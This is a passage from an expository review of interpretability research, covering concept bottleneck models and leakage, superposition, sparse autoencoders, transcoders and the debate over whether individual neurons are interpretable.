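Concepts were also harder to recover from a network that hadn't been trained to predict them. Linear classifiers on the ordinary network's activations, the same tool as in TCAV, got 9.3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent for the bottleneck models. When Koh and colleagues placed each species against a different kind of background in training than in testing, the ordinary network's error in identifying species rose to 62.7 percent and the joint model's to 48.2 percent. The joint model may have done better because many species share an attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

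The main drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data. Newer versions avoid most of this work by having a language model propose the concepts and CLIP score each picture for them. Kolek and colleagues compared their learned questions with four bottleneck methods that use CLIP, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
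| PCBM, which adds a bottleneck to a trained network | 82.08% | 56.00% |
| Label-free, with concepts from a language model | 86.77% | 67.45% |
| LaBo, with concepts from a language model | 87.52% | 67.36% |
| Res-CBM, which adds concepts to fill gaps in the list | 88.03% | 67.91% |
| Learned questions (up to 128 and 823) | 88.55% | 68.02% |

The lead of the learned questions is small, and an explanation with 823 answers isn't one that a person would read. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that automatic vocabularies work only where people can put the relevant concepts into words and a general-purpose model knows the field. (The Neural Concept Verifier, which uses concepts in a prover-verifier game, belongs to "How the choice of features changes what can be guaranteed".)

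### Concepts that carry extra information

In that comparison, Kolek and colleagues used CLIP's numerical scores rather than yes-or-no answers, to match the other methods. Elsewhere they insist on yes-or-no answers, because a score can contain information beyond whether the concept is present. Researchers call this leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of learning from labelled concepts.

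Imagine a bottleneck with the single concept "pixel 2 lit" and these scores:

| Image | Score for "pixel 2 lit" |
|---|---|
| Pixel 2 lit, class 1 | 0.9 |
| Pixel 2 lit, class 0 | 0.8 |
| Pixel 2 dark, class 1 | 0.2 |
| Pixel 2 dark, class 0 | 0.1 |

The scores are always correct when rounded to yes or no. But the exact score reveals the class, so it provides 1 bit of information about the class, while the true concept provides 0.19. This causes harm when a user intervenes. The image 0100 has a score of 0.8, and the model correctly outputs class 0. If a user confirms that pixel 2 is lit, the score is set to 1, which is closest to 0.9, and the model will probably switch to class 1, which is wrong.

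*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of leakage. For a concept c with predicted value ĉ, it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

which is 0.81 in the example. A companion measure compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. Pixel 2 alone allows 75 percent, so a model that used the leaky scores to reach 100 would have a surplus of 25 points.

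*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both information measures for four designs, each trained once.

| Design | Leakage about the class | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| A vector for each concept (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| A probability distribution for each concept (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two designs with richer representations leak about twice as much information about the class as the ordinary one. The energy-based model scores almost perfectly only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useless without a check that the concepts influence the prediction.

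The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no before predicting the class, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Rounding removes whatever the exact scores would add to the yes-or-no answers, including information that the listed concepts don't cover.

### Vocabularies that leave something out

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model strictly limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck was right 47.61 percent of the time. A hybrid model, which added 500 unlabelled activations to the same 22 concepts, reached 73.31 percent and predicted the concepts almost as well.

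He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unlabelled part to hold whatever the input reveals about the class beyond the concepts. Localisation requires the information in each concept to stay in the component that a user changes when intervening. To encourage both, training adds a penalty for the model's error in predicting the class when every concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, correcting concepts raised the hybrid model's accuracy.

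The hybrid model also seemed to use its concepts the way the strict model does. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45. Without the extra penalty, the hybrid model shared 2.01 with the strict model.

This is good evidence about the largest weights, but 500 smaller ones can still have a large combined effect. They presumably supply most of the extra 26 points of accuracy, and an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves them out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions. That is true of how the model recognises the concepts, but it then predicts the species from those concepts alone. That second step can therefore be explained completely in the strict model,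 though it is less accurate than in the hybrid model, where it can be explained only in part.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, challenge the claim about interventions. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = (expected loss after correcting S) − (expected loss before),

and prove that η can be as large as one likes even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly. Their construction relies on the second part of the model having learned to combine the unlabelled activations with mistaken concepts. Correcting the concepts then breaks the combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful interventions, since they also depend on how the model uses it. The theorem shows how badly they can go wrong.

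The experiment by Verghese and colleagues is more troubling in practice, because it includes the penalty that he recommends. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the loss rose above its starting value at some point, and a busy expert who corrects only three of the 50 concepts may well stop there.

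They therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. This lowered the share of harmful sequences to 51.4 percent and the average maximum harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. Any increase in loss counts as harmful, however small, so the drop in average maximum harm matters more than the 51.4 percent of sequences that are still harmful. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what determines the species.

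TCAV tests only the concepts that people choose, so it can miss others that matter to the network. Kim and colleagues found that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms, but they knew to test for arms because other researchers had already produced pictures of what the network associated with dumbbells, and the pictures showed an arm holding them. Methods that learn directions without labels, covered in "Features as directions inside a network", try to find such concepts without a list chosen in advance.

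### Names that don't match their meaning

A listed concept can also have a different meaning in the model than it has for an expert, sometimes because of the labels. The bird annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is labelled that way. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same rule for their questions. "Has black wings" then means "belongs to a species whose members mostly have black wings", and a network could predict it by recognising the species first.

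In the four-pixel example, pixel 2 is lit in most images of class 1 and dark in most images of class 0. After the same vote, it would count as lit in every image of class 1 and dark in every image of class 0. Asking whether pixel 2 is lit would then provide 1 bit of information instead of 0.19, because the answer would always match the class.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results for birds optimistic, and in their interventions they corrected only attributes visible in the photograph. Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual images instead. The knee X-rays also have individual labels, though most reflect a single radiologist's reading rather than a consensus.

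Automatic labels introduce other errors. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, CLIP's labels for a photograph of a jellyfish included a yes for "anemone". This may be partly because of how they turn scores into answers. They count an answer as yes if its score is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores for that picture across the list of questions. At least one question therefore always gets a yes, even if nothing on the list is in the picture, and adding an unrelated question can change the answer about anemones.

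Concepts defined by examples can drift from their intended meaning in a similar way. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. The "CEO" direction evidently represented suits, which the example photographs had in common.

High accuracy on the concept labels doesn't rule out such problems. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary of the early evidence, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Successful interventions don't rule out such problems either. In one of his experiments, he set 22 neurons in an ordinary network to the true values of 22 bird attributes during training, but never trained them to predict those attributes. Correcting these neurons after training improved the classification.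 Yet the matching neuron was more active for a photograph with an attribute than for one without it only about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance and about 94 percent for the trained concept predictors.

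## Features as directions inside a network

Other methods start without a list of concepts, so researchers look for features in the network's activations first and name them afterwards. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that in traditional machine learning, features are attributes of the input data. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes, they are directions in activation space. This space has one axis for each neuron in a layer, so every input becomes a point in it. Moving along a direction can change the activations of many neurons at once.

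In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature. They reject "any function of the input" as too broad, because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature on a par with "cat" and "car". They reject "a property that people understand" as too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structures might discover a chemical pattern unknown to chemists. They prefer the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. This definition also refers to a larger network than the one under study, so in practice researchers look for directions instead.

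### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a layer stores features by adding up directions. For an input x, the layer's activations are

h(x) ≈ z1(x) a1 + z2(x) a2 + … + zm(x) am,

where ai is the direction of feature i and zi(x) is its strength, for example how strongly a sentence expresses happiness. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. A famous early example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen".

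Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so one layer is enough to read a feature stored as a direction. Features stored in other ways would generally take more layers to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. The evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found that they can read or alter many concepts along a single direction, but that some concepts need several dimensions or a curve.

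*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with strengths 2 and 1 has activations (2.6, 0.8). Multiplying these by 1 and −0.75 respectively and adding the results gives 2, the strength of "cat", because (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the direction for "happy". So "cat" has one direction for writing, (1, 0), and another for reading, (1, −0.75). For accurate reading, each reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, but the writing directions can be close to one another.

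### From directions to sets of inputs

A direction and a threshold together define the set of inputs whose activations extend further along the direction than the threshold. In the four-pixel network, a direction is a list of weights, one each for h1, h2 and h3.

| Direction | Threshold | Images above the threshold | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | Pixels 1 and 2 lit |
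| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0110, 0111, 1110, 1111 | Pixels 2 and 3 lit |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0011, 0111, 1011, 1111 | Pixels 3 and 4 lit |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | All eight images of class 1 | A lit pair anywhere |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 1110, 0111, 1111 | At least two lit pairs |

Each hidden unit picks out one patch, and the direction (1, 1, 1) over the hidden units picks out exactly class 1. No direction over the pixels could do that. The class 1 images 1100 and 0011 together light each pixel once, and so do the class 0 images 1010 and 0101. Any weighting of the pixels therefore gives both pairs the same total, so the two class 1 images can't both score above a threshold while the two class 0 images score below it.

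Most sets have no direction. The 16 images produce only seven different lists of activations, and directions with thresholds can pick out 72 of the 65,536 possible sets, counting the empty set and the set of all images. Each image then has 36 features instead of 32,768. Class 1 is still one of the 72, but it now explains something, because a direction for it in a layer shows that the network has computed the answer by that layer.

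A direction also gives each image a strength. Along (1, 1, 1), the image 1100 has strength 1 and 1111 has strength 3, because the hidden layer counts lit pairs. The set of class-1 images contains both but doesn't distinguish their strengths.

Researchers can also intervene on a direction by changing the activations along it and running the rest of the network to see what happens. For example, setting h1 to 0 makes the network assign 1100 to class 0. Removing the component along (1, 1, 1) makes it assign every image to class 0. For 1100, this changes the activations from (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which add up to 0.

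Intervention can distinguish features that pick out the same set. The direction (1, 2, 3) with a threshold of 0.5 selects the eight images of class 1, just as (1, 1, 1) does. But removing (1, 2, 3) from the activations for image 1100 leaves values that add up to 4/7, so the network still outputs class 1. Only the intervention shows that the output depends on (1, 1, 1).

### Fitting many directions into few dimensions

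A space with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably needs many more features than it has neurons in a layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain this with two features, each present or absent, that share a single number, h = f1 − f2. A decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in 0.25 percent, and the decoder misses about 5 percent of each feature's variance. A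 linear decoder, which has no ReLU, misses at least half, however rare the features are.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

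With more dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. *Representational Capacity* (2026) derives this from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about preserving distances when points move into a space with fewer dimensions. Garg and colleagues give a more direct proof. They build each direction from d random entries, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is the average of d random signs, and these mostly cancel out:

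P(overlap larger than μ in size) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

With 10,000 dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than μ = 0.1 is at most about 4 × 10^−22. A billion random directions form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is below 1 in 5,000. If none does, every pair is within six degrees of a right angle. With 100 dimensions, the same formula gives a bound above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

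Small overlaps can still add up. If ten features are active and each overlaps with an absent eleventh by 0.1, the eleventh can look fully present. For m features with at most k active at once, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly, and that nearly as many are necessary. Slower, nonlinear recovery methods need only about k log(m/k). The linear requirement doesn't fall substantially if each reading direction has its own threshold and is used only to detect whether a feature is present. These theorems show how much a layer could store, which may be more than a trained network does store.

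### The toy-model experiment

Researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022, but Elhage and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that training produces it. Their network squeezes a list of n features x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀ projects onto the same directions. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

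With five features and two dimensions, which features the network stored, and how, depended on the sparsity S. When all features were always active, it stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because interference always increased the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduced it.

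A larger version had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much space a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

D(i) = |W(i)|² / Σ (Ŵ(i) · W(j))²,

where W(i) is the feature's direction, Ŵ(i) is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j, including i. For a feature in an opposite pair, D is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As sparsity increased, the values did not fall smoothly but clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons.

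Elhage and colleagues supplied the features, and in the larger version made them independent and equally rare. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can arise, but not that it arises in a language model. They say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is the usual evidence for superposition, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and training rotates both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another cause. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own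 correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in one context, the average prediction loss is 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features as overlapping directions, the task is to recover them from the activations alone, without knowing either the directions or the strengths. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns both. It has two parts:

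- The encoder computes the strengths, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).
- The decoder rebuilds the activations, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the layer's list of activations, and z has one entry for each latent. There are usually many more latents than neurons in the layer. Each latent has a reading direction in the encoder and a writing direction in the decoder. This has caused some confusion about which direction is the "true" feature, although a feature can have both, as "cat" does in the earlier example.

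Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z1 + z2 + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths, which keeps most latents at 0 for any given input. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so the training procedure can't use it to determine which way to adjust. Designers also fix the length of the writing directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

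The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, a side effect called shrinkage. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, the autoencoder's estimate z minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9.

The penalty also doesn't always lead to the units that the network uses. In the four-pixel network, an autoencoder with three latents can copy h1, h2 and h3 exactly, and the strengths then add up to 12 over the eight images of class 1. With six latents, it can give each of the six patterns of activity its own direction, which lowers the total to about 9.6 with equally good reconstruction. The penalty therefore favours the six latents, one of which is active only for 1111. The designer's choice of dictionary size thus influences which directions the algorithm finds (a problem taken up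 in "Whether a network has one correct set of features").

Newer variants replace the L1 penalty and so avoid shrinkage.

| Variant | Latents that stay active | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All with a positive value | Sum of the strengths |
| TopK | The k largest for each input | None |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest across a batch of n inputs | None |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own learned threshold | Number of active latents |

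*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses TopK, which lets the designer set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. But a simple input then gets as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets the total for a whole batch instead, so complicated inputs can have more active latents. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, because otherwise a latent's activity on one text would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

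*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders. This activation function leaves a latent's value unchanged if it exceeds that latent's threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. The training penalty counts active latents, and because this count changes only in jumps, training uses an artificial slope near each threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU. A JumpReLU latent is a direction with a threshold, so it picks out a set of inputs and gives each one a strength.

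### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues gave the first large demonstration, using a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and focused on one with 4,096 latents. In a test on 100 million samples, 168 of these latents were never active and 292 were almost never active. The later evaluations excluded both groups.

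To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text were in Arabic script, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent were, so the latent's set has a precision of 0.81 for Arabic script. Among tokens that activated it with a strength above 5, the share rose to 98 percent. A higher threshold raises the precision but lowers the coverage. The latent also missed some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent instead.

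A label based on examples doesn't show what the latent does in the network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues set the latent's strength to 0 and ran the rest of the model, which then predicted Arabic tokens less well. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 with the latent fixed at its highest observed strength, and the model produced text that fitted the label. These effects are independent evidence because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output. The feature would have been hard to find by looking at neurons. Across all neurons' 20 strongest examples, Arabic script appeared just once, and the neuron most similar to the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

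Bricken and colleagues chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To judge more typical latents, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing if one sees only the strongest examples. He scored 412 intervals of activation strength. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it rests on one author's judgement.

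Automated labelling also ranked latents above neurons. The language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron from examples, then used the description to predict its strength on text Claude hadn't seen. The predictions were clearly better for latents. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge whether the latent or neuron should make a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

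To check how much of the layer the latents captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Measured against a baseline with all 512 neurons set to 0, the reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent. They warn that capturing the rest may require very many rare features.

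They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the others made little sense to them. The trained model's richer latents therefore reflect something that model learned, rather than just patterns in the text.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and current practice

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, using a sparse set of latents. The hidden layer of the four-pixel network has the same form, since it computes the number of lit pairs from the pixels through three units that are usually 0.

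A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders, or 171 for 18 layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when researchers replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts. A crosscoder reads several layers into one set of latents and has a separate decoder for each layer, so a feature that persists through five layers appears once instead of five times. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models together to compare the models.

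Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to far larger models, and the L1 version from 2023 now serves mainly as a baseline. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK throughout. But better reconstruction has not reliably made latents more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends three tests for a latent: removing it should remove the behaviour, activating it alone should produce the behaviour, and it should affect only the concept in its label. In the four-pixel network, h1 fails the first test on 1110, because h2 produces class 1 without it.

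Intervention has become more important because ordinary scores can be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights doesn't rule out this problem, because it randomised the language model but still trained the autoencoder normally.

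Shi and colleagues also distinguish between showing that changing a direction changes behaviour as expected and showing that the direction is the one the network uses. There is good evidence that changing the Arabic latent has the expected effect, but more is needed to show that the network uses that exact direction, since a neighbouring one could have similar effects. For example, in the four-pixel network, adding (1, 2, 3) to the activations of 0101 changes the output to class 1, just as adding (1, 1, 1) does.

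## Features as neurons, subspaces and causal variables

Neighbouring directions can have nearly the same effect, so a researcher who treats directions as features needs a reason to prefer one of them. One way to avoid this choice is to treat the network's own neurons as features. Another is to let a feature be a plane or a curved surface. Researchers who work on causal abstraction start instead with a guess about the algorithm a network follows, and treat any part of the activations that plays the role of a variable in that algorithm as a feature.

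### Why a neuron is a natural unit

The argument for neurons rests on the nonlinearity, the step that acts on each hidden unit separately, which in the four-pixel network is the ReLU. The image 1100 gives the three units the values 1, 0 and −1 before the ReLU and (1, 0, 0) after it, so the output is class 1. Suppose an engineer rotated the axes of the first and third units by 45 degrees, applied the ReLU to the new coordinates, and rotated them back. The new coordinates would be 0 and √2, so the ReLU would change nothing, and rotating back would give (1, 0, −1). These values add up to 0, which puts the image in class 0. After the ReLU, the engineer could rotate the axes by any angle without changing any image's class, as long as the output weights were adjusted to match.

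A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's own arithmetic singles out. In a language model, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. These blocks add their results to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector. A neuron therefore has a reading side and a writing direction, like a latent in a sparse autoencoder, but both are part of the model itself, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size and there is no reconstruction error.

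### Circuits built from neurons

Most researchers nevertheless gave up on neurons as features. The best-known reason was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. In a study of a one-layer model by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls that in a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

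Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with autoencoders took activations from the wrong point in the MLP block. Those comparisons used the block's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together and the axes have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the nonlinearity.

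They compared the two on subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The score m is the model's preference for the right form over the wrong one. A circuit is a small set of units that is supposed to produce this preference. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and calculated

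faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged).

A perfect circuit scores 1. Averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone should give a score of 0. For each of four sentence patterns, 300 pairs of sentences were used to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of block outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP to estimate how much each unit matters. RelP holds the nonlinear steps at their values for the current input and traces the preference back through the network in a single pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

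In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched those other researchers had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

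The steering results are good evidence that some neurons have a clear role. But the diagram shows less than a tenth of the selected neurons, and Arora and colleagues chose those neurons based on their descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one meaning.

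### Whether a neuron has one job

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons do mean one thing. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive. He calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

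Cammarata also revisits the older evidence from InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of those neurons were easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had several for particular kinds of car. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

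He attributes most of what still looks like mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to new patterns related to earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to ignore. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the figure a rough guide.

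Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, name three findings that would have counted against neurons:

- Single neurons rarely play an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions are meaningful.
- Each neuron responds strongly to such varied inputs that no short description covers them.
- Descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

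They tested for all three in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to 0 raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

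The 95 percent comes from a test that should be easy, because it involves telling a passage about Colorado, for example, from random text rather than from a passage about Utah. The 73 percent is better evidence, because that test uses the description to predict activations token by token and measures their effect on the model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but has the same output each time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to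 other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

This result and the older evidence can both be correct because they address different questions. The 2023 raters judged whether the inputs that activate a neuron have something in common. The inputs that activate the "John" neuron share little except the next word, so it is a poor feature if a feature is a set of similar inputs, but a good one if a feature is a contribution to the output. The difference matters in practice, since Shone and Dunlap report in Part 2 that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

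### How many neurons one prediction takes

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each one, the test found how many neurons the model must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In every family of ordinary, single-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
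|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit are consistent with these numbers because they account for one narrow contrast, while the table covers the whole prediction. Individual neurons may still be easy to understand, but nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. Someone therefore has to group the neurons, and choosing the groups brings back some of the freedom of choice that using neurons was meant to remove.

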